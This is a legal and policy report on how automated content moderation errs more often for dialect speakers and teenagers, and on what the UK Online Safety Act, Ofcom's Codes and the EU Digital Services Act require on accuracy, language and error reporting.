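# Legal duties of care when AI moderation fails particular linguistic communities

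## How automated moderation fails groups of speakers, and what a duty of care is

Social media platforms use software to find posts that break the law or the platform's own rules, and to delete them or show them to fewer people. The software makes more mistakes with some ways of speaking than with others. It may delete a harmless post because of a dialect word, or leave up a threat because its training data did not contain the slang. Lawmakers in the UK, the EU and the US have passed or proposed duties for platforms. One influential model for these duties is the duty of care, which comes from the law of accidents. Whether unequal mistakes can breach such a duty depends on where the mistakes come from and what sort of duty it is.

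In this report, a linguistic community is a group of people who share a language, a dialect, or a way of speaking tied to age or social group. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own regular vocabulary and grammar. Moroccan Arabic is a dialect, as is African-American English, which millions of people in the United States speak. Youth speech is the fast-changing slang, abbreviations and emoji that mainly children and teenagers use.

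### One post through the system

*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) quotes the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as an example of African-American English. "Den" means "then", "finna" marks something about to happen, and "af" is online slang used for emphasis. The tweet is a harmless remark about being bored and having a phone that is about to run out of battery.

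A moderation system usually has to identify a post's language first, because many text tools handle only certain languages. Langid.py, a popular open-source language identifier, misclassified one tweet as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The problem was worst in short messages. In tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's own tool recognised 54.0% of those in language typical of African-American neighbourhoods as English, compared with 73.7% of those in language typical of white neighbourhoods. That tool's gap nearly disappeared in tweets of more than ten words. These tools are old, but specialists still report similar faults. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who build language tools or harmful-content detectors, most of them for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Tamil researchers told them that language identifiers often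 cannot distinguish a mix of Tamil and English from a mix of Kannada or Telugu and English.

The next step is the classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it, sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone. The second system acts when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a platform deletes everything above 0.9 and sends everything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person (the numbers are invented). The word "die", surrounded by words that were rare in the classifier's training data, might bring the tweet's score to 0.7.

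That score depends on the examples engineers used to build the classifier, and these are poor for dialects. There are often few of them, so companies fill the gap with machine translation, but Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate tends to use outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English. Preparing the text for training can also introduce errors. Many systems cut words down to their roots, and one tool that does this reduces a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the word for "sprout", so the classifier ignores it.

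Labelling can also hide differences between dialects. People mark each example as acceptable or not, and where they disagree the majority normally decides the label. One interviewee gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. Annotators from different places would label the same post differently, and a single label would not record that difference. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, kept every individual judgement. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one for sexism. In a first pilot they had selected annotators by country of residence alone, and some labels diverged markedly from the rest, so they then required nationality, birthplace and residence all to match. The models they tested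 still made more errors on the comments that divided the annotators.

At 0.7, the tweet goes to a human reviewer. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), automation routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. But a category like "Arabic" or "Swahili" can be too broad. A practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand.

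The fullest account of this step from inside a platform is BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, a 2022 review that Meta commissioned from a business consultancy after the violence of May 2021. BSR thought that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who knew the dialect. It also thought that Meta's Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, both because the dialect is less common and because the classifiers learn from the labels of human reviewers, whose errors they probably reproduce. Meta describes each reviewer's decision as training for its technology, so one mistake can affect later decisions. BSR listed the routing and the classifiers as possible causes of wrongful removals and said Meta should investigate them further. It had no data on how much content in Israel and Palestine broke the rules, and it measured no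 error rate for any dialect. In November 2024 Meta began sending Arabic posts first to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects fewer errors as a result, but its update gives no error figures from before or after the change.

If the reviewer deletes the tweet, the writer can appeal. At Meta, a successful appeal also cancels the strike, a recorded violation that can lead to further restrictions on an account. BSR found that strikes from wrongful deletions stayed in place for users who had not appealed. It also noted that Meta notified people when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts, and people are unlikely to appeal a restriction they don't know about. Someone targeted by a harmful post that the system missed has to report it. Meta says its technology may decide whether to act on such a report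 without human review.

Large language models are now replacing parts of this arrangement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes new systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online and can follow regional code words, emoji and slang. The older systems covered about 80 languages. Meta says it will switch only where the new systems consistently beat the old ones in tests. It reports gains so far in handling scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but does not break them down by language or dialect.

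### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an acceptable post that the system flags or removes, and a false negative is a harmful post that it misses. Over-enforcement occurs when false positives accumulate for one community and too much of its acceptable speech is removed. Under-enforcement means leaving up too much content that harms the community.

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests on comments in Moroccan dialect, two kinds of model had fairly similar overall scores but tended to make different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, tended to produce false positives, for example by flagging religious advice about modest dress that most Moroccan annotators did not consider sexist. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on the labelled comments tended to produce false negatives. They missed implicit, prescriptive sexism, such as a polite comment telling women to stay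 out of paid work.

Two invented examples show how moderation can fail teenagers. A fourteen-year-old writes "I'm dead" and a skull emoji under a friend's joke, meaning that it was funny, and a self-harm classifier flags the comment. The same week, classmates write "let him cook" under a humiliating video of a boy in their year. The phrase normally encourages someone who is doing well, but here it encourages the ridicule, and a classifier trained only on the usual sense lets it through. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested language models on phrases like these; Mehta was in middle school at the time. Some of the difficulty comes from adults rather than software. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) examines language that young people find hurtful and adults tend to think harmless. If adults supply the labels, a classifier can agree with every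 label and still miss this language.

A moderation system can be both too strict and too lenient with the same community. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect, with 100 harmful posts in each set. At a given threshold, it catches 90 of the harmful standard English posts and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 acceptable ones. It is less able to process the dialect, so the scores of harmful and acceptable posts overlap more, and it catches only 60 harmful posts while wrongly flagging 90 acceptable ones. Dialect speakers therefore lose more harmless posts and also see more abuse. Lowering the threshold for the dialect would catch more abuse but also remove more acceptable posts, and raising it would do the reverse. Only a classifier that better separates harmful posts from acceptable ones can improve both figures at once.

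Classifiers that rely on particular words make the same two kinds of error. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Such a service flags people who reclaim a slur or argue against abuse, and misses coded abuse that names no group. In the audit, LGBTQIA+ people fared badly on both counts.

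When a platform has no classifier at all for a language, it errs mainly by missing abuse. In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found more over-enforcement of Arabic per user and more under-enforcement of Hebrew, and it attributed the under-enforcement largely to the missing classifier and a loss of Hebrew-speaking staff. A platform that responds to a complaint about missed abuse by building a weak classifier may therefore only replace under-enforcement with over-enforcement.

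### From negligence to a statutory duty

In English law the duty of care belongs to negligence, the body of rules under which a person can claim compensation for harm that someone else's carelessness caused. The claimant has to prove four things:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty to avoid this kind of injury;
- the defendant breached it by falling short of reasonable care;
- the breach caused the damage;
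- the damage was not too remote or unforeseeable.

The boy in the video would struggle with nearly all of them. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, point out that courts rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties did, and his classmates wrote the comments. Courts have also been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness. To prove causation, he would have to show that a better classifier would have caught these comments in time. The writer of the wrongly deleted tweet has an even weaker case, because losing the chance to say something is hardly the kind of damage negligence law is meant to compensate.

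Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed a way round these obstacles in 2018, with support from the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They compared a platform to a public space that a company has built and runs. Parliament already requires employers and occupiers of land to look after the people on their premises, and Woods and Perrin took their wording from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Platforms would have to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that using the service does not harm its users, and would owe a somewhat weaker duty to others it affects.

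"Reasonably practicable" is a lower standard than "possible". A company may leave out a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and it does not breach the duty by failing to guard against a danger nobody knew about. In a case about a dialect, the argument would be about what a better classifier or more reviewers would cost, how much harm they would prevent, and whether the company should have foreseen the problem.

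The regulator would enforce this through a cycle that Woods and Perrin compare to pollution control. The regulator draws up a template for measuring harm. Companies take the measurements, publish them with a plan, act on the plan and measure again. If harm has not fallen, the regulator may conclude that the company is in breach. But the cycle measures harm across a whole service, so the total can fall while harm within one linguistic community rises. The measurements will not show this unless the template requires separate figures for that community.

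Under the duty Woods and Perrin proposed, a platform would have to satisfy the regulator, but individuals would get no right to sue, so a person the platform failed might have no claim at all. A statutory duty can include a right to sue, as the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 does for visitors hurt on unsafe premises. Woods and Perrin decided against one because litigation is expensive, legal aid is scarce, and a single user is no match for a large platform. They suggested instead that approved advocacy groups could bring a "super-complaint" to the regulator.

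The proposal had critics, including the internet lawyer Graham Smith, and the comparison with premises is weak in places. A wet floor is dangerous to anyone who walks on it, whereas the harm in a sentence depends on who reads it and in which dialect. Stricter moderation also deletes some people's harmless posts, while mopping a floor takes nothing away from other visitors. Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator to weigh freedom of expression, and they wanted outside checks that companies do not favour some groups' rights over others'. But the harms they list include threats, fraud and bullying, not wrongful removal, so the duty fits under-enforcement much better than over-enforcement. According to the Online Safety Act Network, a civil-society body that Woods advises, the proposal became the framework for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

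### Three kinds of rule

Laws can regulate errors in quite different ways, so the term "duty of care" is too loose to settle a case about error rates. An example is the classifier described earlier, which catches 90 of 100 harmful posts in standard English and 60 of 100 in a dialect.

An accuracy obligation is a legal duty to reach a stated level of correctness. If a law required platforms to catch 80 in 100 for every community, catching only 60 would be a breach, however hard the company had tried.

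A process duty is a legal duty to assess risks and run proportionate systems, whatever error rate results. Under this duty, the 60 is only evidence. A company that catches 60 may well have complied if it tested its classifier on the dialect, saw the result and hired reviewers who speak it, while a company that catches 85 but never checked may not have. The Woods and Perrin duty is mostly of this kind, although their cycle moves it somewhat towards an accuracy obligation, because a failure to reduce harm can count against a company.

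A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish figures, but it doesn't set a level they must meet. The company complies by publishing its figure of 60. It may even comply by publishing one average for all its users, unless the rule requires disaggregated figures, meaning separate error figures for each group or language.

For each law that might apply to a dialect or to youth speech, the questions are which of these rules it contains, whether it covers wrongful removals as well as missed harm, who can enforce it, and what they would have to prove beyond the fact that moderation works less well for those speakers.

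## What the UK Online Safety Act requires on accuracy and language

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which people can see what other users post, including foreign ones with a significant number of UK users. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it. The Act consists almost entirely of process duties, which fall on the company behind a service (the "provider"). No section sets an error rate for moderation. Ofcom's Codes of Practice mention languages as something to consider when staffing a moderation team. Accuracy and bias are explicitly mentioned mainly in the rules on automated detection.

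### Risk assessment

Section 9 requires providers to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will come across illegal content, which means content that amounts to an offence the Act covers. Over 130 of these are priority offences, the most serious group, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). They include threats to kill, harassment, stirring up racial hatred and fraud. The provider has to consider who its users are, how its algorithms spread content, how severe the harm might be, and how its systems raise or lower the risk. Those systems include proactive technology, the Act's term for tools that look for content or behaviour without waiting for a report.

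The section 9 assessment should cover a classifier that misses more threats in a dialect than in standard English, since speakers of the dialect face a higher risk than the average user. Section 9 does not mention languages or dialects, however, so the provider has to identify this risk itself. The provider must also carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the service. Replacing older classifiers with large language models, as Meta is doing, probably counts as a significant change, so a company planning to do this would have to assess beforehand whether the new system would be less accurate than the old one on any community's posts.

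Section 11 adds a separate, more specific assessment for services that children are likely to use. The provider must estimate how many children it has in different age groups and consider the risks to each group separately, so an assessment that treats everyone under 18 alike does not meet the requirement. Separate consideration suits youth speech because thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds often use different slang.

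The children's assessment must also cover harmful content that particularly affects people with a certain characteristic or members of a certain group. The Act leaves "group" open, so speakers of a dialect could plausibly be one. In practice, the harm such content does to a group is hard to separate from how well a classifier works in the group's language. If children who speak Somali receive much of their abuse in Somali, they will see more of it when the classifier cannot process Somali. A company might still argue that the wording is about content that hurts a group, such as racist abuse, and not about the classifier's accuracy in the group's language.

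*Lessons in online safety*, a summary of Ofcom's review by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that providers' assessments struggled to explain how their safety measures work and how they know the measures are effective, especially in content moderation. A provider that has never tested its classifier on a dialect cannot explain how it knows the classifier works for people who speak that dialect. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, 94% had moderation processes but only 67% had completed an illegal content risk assessment, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments kept by the law firm Reed Smith. Ofcom cautions that the sample is not representative.

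### The safety duties

Section 10 requires a provider to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks identified in its risk assessment. It must also run proportionate systems designed to take illegal content down swiftly once the provider becomes aware of it. A well-designed system can still miss individual posts, so a missed threat doesn't prove a breach.

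What counts as proportionate depends mainly on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. A global platform with a documented problem in Punjabi would therefore find it hard to defend having no Punjabi-speaking reviewers, while a small forum might defend it easily. This gives providers an incentive not to test their classifiers on Punjabi, because any gap they find counts against them and needs fixing. The Act guards against deliberate ignorance by requiring the risk assessment to be suitable and sufficient.

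Section 10 covers only illegal content, whereas section 12, the equivalent duty for children, requires systems designed to protect children in the relevant age groups from several kinds of legal but harmful content. One kind is bullying content, which can include content that humiliates or degrades its target. The invented "let him cook" comments under a humiliating video of a schoolboy could qualify. If the same classmates posted such comments under a humiliating video of an adult, the platform would have no comparable duty unless the comments amounted to an offence.

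The list of content harmful to children may soon grow. In October 2026 Ofcom recommended adding depression content and body stigma content, according to Reed Smith. This would make interpreting youth speech more important, because teenagers often joke about death and despair. A classifier for depression content would have to distinguish "I'm dead" under a funny video from the same words meant seriously.

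The Act also regulates how a provider judges whether a post is illegal. Under section 192, a provider should treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to an offence, and it must use all the relevant information that is reasonably available to it. The provider's size and capacity affect what is reasonably available, as does whether people or automated systems make the judgement. Under this test, a provider should not treat the tweet about the dying phone as illegal, because the ordinary meaning of "finna" is easy to find and nothing in the sentence suggests a threat. A large company would struggle to argue that this information was not reasonably available. It is much less clear whether a court would expect an automated system to have it.

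Providers can often avoid deciding whether a post is illegal. When a provider suspects that it is, Ofcom's Codes let the provider consider instead whether the post breaks its own terms of service, provided the terms prohibit that type of illegal content. Many platforms' terms prohibit more than the criminal law does, so a provider can correctly apply its terms and remove a legal post. Dialect speakers may therefore lose harmless posts that the provider never judged to be illegal.

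Section 10 requires a provider to explain in its terms how it protects people from illegal content, and to apply those terms consistently. This might help linguistic communities that moderation fails. A speaker of African-American English could argue that a company applies its rule against threats inconsistently if it flags her jokes but not other users'. The company would answer that it ran the same classifier at the same threshold on every post. The Act doesn't define "consistently", and both readings are reasonable, though consistency is easier to prove under the company's.

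### Complaints, freedom of expression and who can act

Section 21 requires providers to let users complain about illegal content and about a provider's failure to meet its duties. Users can also appeal if the provider takes down their post because it considers it illegal, or warns, suspends or bans them over such a post. The complaints procedure must be easy to access and use, including for children. An English-only form arguably fails that test for someone who reads only Bengali, but section 21 has no explicit rule about the language of complaints.

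Users can make a separate complaint when proactive technology has removed their posts or made them harder to find. This could help dialect speakers, but it applies only if the user believes that the provider used the technology in breach of its terms of service, or in a way the terms do not contemplate. If the terms describe a classifier that limits the reach of suspect posts, a Tamil speaker whose posts it keeps limiting by mistake may have no grounds for this complaint. She also has to know that her posts were limited, which was the difficulty BSR found at Meta.

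Section 22 is the main protection against over-enforcement. When a provider chooses and applies its safety measures, it must "have particular regard to" the importance of protecting users' freedom of expression within the law. This is weaker than the safety duties, such as the section 10 duty to manage risks effectively, because a provider can take freedom of expression seriously and still decide against it. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026) lists "baked-in over-removal" of users' content among the complaints of the Act's critics, and notes that its supporters complain that Ofcom is too cautious. Both complaints can be justified for a community that suffers from both over-removal and under-enforcement.

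The largest services, which Ofcom will designate as Category 1, must also assess how their safety measures affect freedom of expression and publish the assessment. Section 71 requires them to run systems designed to ensure that they remove posts and ban users only in accordance with their terms of service. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty against wrongful removal, but it too concerns the design of systems, and companies can write broad terms.

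Categorised services must also publish transparency reports, and Ofcom sends each one a yearly notice setting out what its report must include. Ofcom could use the notice to ask for error figures by language, but the Act does not require it to. As of October 2026, Ofcom was still telling these services to prepare for the new reports, according to Reed Smith.

Individuals cannot sue a provider for breaching its safety duties. Users may have a claim for breach of contract if a provider removes a post against its own terms, and section 72 requires providers to tell them about that right. Those terms usually give the provider a good deal of discretion, so few such claims will be easy.

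Section 169 gives a community a better route, the "super-complaint" that Woods and Perrin suggested. An eligible organisation can complain to Ofcom that a feature of one or more services creates a material risk of significant harm to users, or significantly damages their freedom of expression. It can do so on behalf of "a particular group" of users. A complaint about a single service has to be particularly important or concern a particularly large number of people. Section 169 is unusual in the Act because it treats missed abuse and wrongful removal alike, so an advocacy group that had measured a gap across several platforms could present evidence of both in one complaint.

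### What following the Codes achieves

The Act's duties are general, and Ofcom's Codes of Practice recommend specific measures for meeting them. Under section 49, a provider that takes the recommended measures counts as complying with the duties they relate to. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* calls this a "safe harbour". The measures are optional, and the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* to one set of amendments notes that a provider may choose alternatives if it can show that they are equally effective. A provider that does so must record what it did and why it thinks this meets its duties.

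Ofcom amends the Codes often. According to its *Online safety regulatory documents*, the current illegal content Code for user-to-user services took effect on 2 November 2026, replacing a version that had been in force for little more than a month. The last two rounds of amendments covered intimate images and crisis response. The wording below comes from Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft of 25 June 2026 that already included measures on both. The draft is marked as not in force, so a formal complaint should quote the current text.

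Three measures in this Code relate most directly to accuracy and language. They apply to large services (those with more than seven million monthly UK users) and to services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. They do not apply to a smaller, low-risk forum for Tamil speakers.

Measure ICU C4 recommends that a provider set and record performance targets for its moderation, covering at least speed and "the accuracy of decision making". The provider should balance speed against accuracy and monitor whether it meets the targets. It chooses its own targets, and the measure does not set a minimum figure, define accuracy or call for a breakdown by group or language.

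An example shows how much room this leaves. It uses recall and precision, which also matter for Ofcom's rules on automated detection. Recall is the share of harmful posts that a system catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Suppose a service carries 19,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect, and one in ten posts in each group is harmful. Suppose also that its classifier makes errors at the same rates as in the earlier invented example.

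| Posts | Recall | Precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English (19,000) | 90.0% | 81.8% | 97.0% |
| Dialect (1,000) | 60.0% | 40.0% | 87.0% |
| Whole service (20,000) | 88.5% | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A provider with a target of 95% correct decisions would easily meet it. For the dialect, though, the classifier does worse than flagging nothing, which would be correct on 90% of the posts. C4 does not require the provider to check accuracy for the dialect separately. Even if the provider did, it might miss the problem, because a common way to measure accuracy is to have a second reviewer check a sample of decisions, and two reviewers who don't know the dialect may make the same mistake.

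Under measure ICU C6, the one that mentions languages, a provider should resource its moderation well enough to carry out its policies and meet its targets, having regard to sudden surges in demand and to the needs of its UK users "in relation to languages", as identified in its risk assessment. If the assessment doesn't identify a language need, the provider has no such need to consider. If it does, the provider should have regard to that need but can decide how many speakers of the language to hire, if any.

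C6 covers only UK users, so it can benefit Moroccans in Britain who post in Moroccan Arabic but not people in Morocco, even if the same reviewers handle posts from both groups.

The 2021 census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers in Wales. Ofcom is subject to Welsh language standards that require it to consider how its policy decisions affect the use of Welsh, but those standards do not bind the platforms it regulates. For a platform, Welsh matters under C6 if its risk assessment identifies a need. A provider may overlook that need because almost all Welsh speakers also speak English, but a moderator still has to be able to read a threat written in Welsh to assess it.

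Dialects are harder to bring under C6. Scots speakers can point to the Scottish Languages Act 2025, which gave Scots official status, and argue that C6 covers it. Multicultural London English, which many young Londoners speak, has no such status and is normally described as a variety of English, so on a strict reading C6 leaves it out. The argument is easier for dialects of other languages. A provider that has recognised a need for Arabic has arguably not met it if its reviewers cannot follow posts in Moroccan Arabic, because the need is to understand what users write.

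Measure ICU C7 recommends that providers give moderators the training and materials they need to do their job. If a provider identifies a gap in moderators' understanding of "a specific kind of illegal harm", it should train them to close it. This works quite well for some youth speech. For example, C7 covers moderators who don't recognise the emoji that dealers use for particular drugs, because they have a gap in their understanding of drug offences. It works less well for a moderator who understands harassment but not the dialect it is written in, because that gap affects every kind of harm.

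Another measure, ICU C5, can make a gap worse. It recommends a policy for prioritising posts for review, based partly on how severe the harm would be and how likely the content is to be illegal. If a classifier estimates that likelihood, a real threat in a dialect it handles poorly will get a low score and wait longer for human review, even though the provider is following the Code.

The Protection of Children Code has its own performance, resourcing and training measures (PCU C4, C6 and C7) for content that is harmful to children. Providers set their own accuracy targets under these measures too. Neither Code has a separate target for posts that children write, where a classifier's trouble with slang would be easiest to see.

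These omissions matter because of the safe harbour. A provider that sets a single accuracy target, meets it, and staffs its moderation in line with a reasonable risk assessment can claim to have followed C4 and C6, even if its classifier performs badly for dialect speakers. The safe harbour also covers wrongful removals, because the Code lists C4, C6 and C7 among its safeguards for freedom of expression, and a provider that implements recommended measures containing such safeguards counts as having met its duty under section 22.

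But the safe harbour covers only the safety duties in section 10, the duty to let users report content and the duties on complaints, as Ofcom sets out at the start of the Code. It does not cover the risk assessment in section 9 or the children's assessment in section 11. A provider can therefore follow every measure in the Code and still be in breach because its assessment was not suitable and sufficient. For someone with evidence of a dialect gap, the most promising argument under the Act is that the provider's assessment never considered the dialect, rather than that its classifier made too many mistakes.

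### Rules on automated detection

Schedule 4 of the Act limits how Ofcom can recommend proactive technology in a Code. Ofcom may not recommend using it to analyse private messages. The technology must be proportionate to the risk, and before choosing it Ofcom must have regard to its "accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias". Ofcom may also set out principles in a Code to make the technology, as far as possible, accurate, effective and free of bias. This is the Act's plainest reference to bias in moderation software. These provisions govern what Ofcom recommends and don't directly regulate the classifiers that platforms already use by choice. They also don't cover tools that only assess posts after a user has reported them, because the Act does not class those as proactive technology.

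In practice, Ofcom began with images. *Service design and user choice*, which explains Ofcom's first Codes of December 2024, describes the aim of the automated measures as detecting and addressing illegal content quickly and accurately, but the measures mostly concern child sexual abuse material. The main one, ICU C9, recommends perceptual hash matching. The software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, so that similar images have similar hashes, and then compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Language plays almost no part in this, but C9 is the fullest example of how Ofcom regulates the accuracy of software.

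Under C9, the provider should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". If it accepts looser matches, it catches more altered copies of illegal images but also flags more innocent pictures. It should consider the risk on its service, the share of flagged images that are false positives, how well its systems identify those false positives, and the importance of not reporting innocent people to the National Crime Agency. It should record how it chose the balance and review that choice at least every six months. Human moderators should check an appropriate proportion of the matches, and the provider should keep statistics on the mistakes they find.

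So C9 produces a good deal of evidence but does not set a single acceptable error rate. A similar measure for text classifiers would help a dialect speaker with a complaint, since the provider would have records of its false positives and of when it last reviewed them. It would help far more if the provider had to break those records down by language, but C9 requires no comparable breakdown for images. Its only rule on unequal treatment is that the organisations supplying the hashes should not use methods for identifying illegal images that "plainly discriminate" on the basis of protected characteristics, a term from the Equality Act 2010.

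In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a much broader measure, under which certain providers would assess whether technology existed that was sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias to detect a range of harms on their services, and would deploy it if so. The harms included fraud, grooming and content encouraging suicide, all of which depend heavily on language. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) points out that providers would also have had to review the tools they already used for these purposes and, if feasible, bring them into line with Ofcom's criteria. This was the most important part of the plan for linguistic communities, because it would have applied a test of bias to text classifiers already in use.

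Ofcom published its decision on 16 November 2026 and did not adopt the broad version. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), certain providers should use proactive technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Ofcom will consult again in spring 2027 on technology for a broader range of harms. The new measure has its own Code, and *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from DCMS, the responsible government department, lists it as "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)".

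None of this is in force yet. The online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid the new Code and the other amendments before Parliament on the day of the decision (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Parliament has 40 days to object, not counting breaks of more than four days such as the Christmas recess. If it does not object, Ofcom issues the measures and they take effect 21 days later, probably in late January or early February 2027 at the earliest.

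Two of the other amendments could make false positives more harmful to dialect speakers and teenagers. One recommends that providers protect children from suspected illegal content in their recommendation feeds while assessing it. A classifier that mislabels a teenager's slang could therefore hide a harmless post from the teenager's friends before anyone has reviewed it. The other recommends sanctions for UK users who share illegal content. If a provider judges illegality less reliably in one dialect, its sanctions against speakers of that dialect will also be less reliable, and the same people will be sanctioned repeatedly.

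### The objection that the tests are vague

Ofcom described its 2025 proposal as "principles-based". Smith suspects Ofcom used that label because the proposal set out how to evaluate and configure technology but gave no concrete parameters for how the technology should perform. He argues that the lack of parameters matters legally because a duty to detect and remove posts affects users' freedom of expression. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on expression must be clear enough for people to foresee, with advice if necessary, how it will apply.

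Suppose one provider sets its fraud classifier to a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, which removes many honest advertisements, while another chooses 60% and 90%, which lets through many scams. Each could call its balance appropriate. "Free from bias" is also hard to apply because no text classifier performs identically for every dialect, and a provider would need to know whether a gap of 5 percentage points is acceptable when one of 30 is not. Users are in a worse position than providers because they cannot see the settings.

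Ofcom's best defence is that Schedule 4 of the Act expressly allows a Code to set out principles for accuracy and bias, so Parliament evidently expected something other than fixed numbers. There are good reasons to avoid fixed numbers, since the right balance depends on the harm. Flagging an innocent family photograph as child abuse could lead to a police investigation, while flagging an honest advertisement costs the seller some business. A number that suited one tool could also be out of date within a year. Under C9, providers should instead record their reasons, carry out regular reviews and use human checks, which at least makes their choices open to inspection.

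But Schedule 4 also requires the measures in a Code to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. A list of things to consider and record may meet that requirement for an ordinary trade-off between false positives and false negatives. It seems not detailed enough for bias, because it doesn't specify which groups to compare. Ofcom could fix much of this without setting a pass mark. It could recommend that providers test text classifiers separately on the main languages and dialects of their UK users and on teenagers' posts, and explain any large gap. The consultation in spring 2027 will be the natural time to ask for this.

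### Technology notices

The Act contains one mechanism with a standard of accuracy. Under section 121, Ofcom can give a provider a technology notice that requires it to use accredited technology against terrorism content or content involving child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Accredited technology is technology that Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has found to meet minimum standards of accuracy. For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead require the provider to use its best endeavours to develop or find technology that meets those standards. A notice can cover private messages for CSEA content, but only public posts for terrorism content. Before giving any notice, Ofcom must conclude that it is necessary and proportionate.

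The terrorism branch matters more for linguistic communities because so much terrorism content is text and speech. A tool has to distinguish praise for a banned organisation from news about it or insults directed at it, and those distinctions often depend on dialect. A platform that used a tool voluntarily could change the settings if the tool removed too many Arabic posts, but one using accredited technology under a notice would be doing what Ofcom had required. The Act does allow the provider to use human moderators alongside the technology, which gives it some room to correct mistakes.

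The standards have been slow to arrive. Ofcom's consultation on them closed in March 2025, according to its annual report to the government on these powers, and Ofcom published its advice on 8 May 2026. Ofcom explained that month that the Secretary of State has to approve and publish the standards, and that Ofcom or its appointee then has to set up a process for accrediting technologies against them. Only after that can Ofcom require a provider to use an accredited tool.

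How well the standards protect speakers of a smaller language will depend on the evidence required for accreditation. An assessor can audit the developer's documents and test results, or run new tests on the tool. An audit will reveal a weakness in Somali only if the assessor asks for results in Somali, and a new test will do so only if it includes enough Somali posts. A single minimum accuracy figure for all languages together would have the same flaw as the single target under C4. Because accreditation applies to the tool rather than to a particular platform, every service required to install the tool would then have the same weakness.

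## What the EU Digital Services Act requires on accuracy and language

The Digital Services Act is a 2022 EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official database of law, lists it as in force. Like the UK's Online Safety Act, it sets no minimum accuracy for moderation. It does require the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated tools in each official language, which the UK Act does not. Speakers of dialects, migrant languages and slang depend mainly on process duties, which are broader and much vaguer.

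Most duties grow with the size of the company. The heaviest fall on very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. Quotations from the Act below follow the agreed text issued by the Council of the European Union (2022).

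### Figures that platforms must publish

Article 15 requires online services that carry or host other people's content to report on their moderation at least once a year. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt. Article 15(1)(e) requires companies that moderate with automated tools to describe the tools' purposes and safeguards and to give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It only requires disclosure, so a company can comply even if the accuracy it reports is very poor.

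The Act does not define accuracy or error, and the choice of definition can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose a classifier removes 100,000 posts in a year, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 1% (1,000 of 100,000) or 25% (1,000 of 4,000). Neither figure counts wrongly removed posts that nobody appealed or harmful posts that the classifier missed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) works through one possible way of measuring accuracy and discusses the need for legal clarification.

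A common template for transparency reports has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The template standardises the format, content and reporting periods. This makes reports easier to compare, but two platforms' error rates are still not comparable if they count errors differently.

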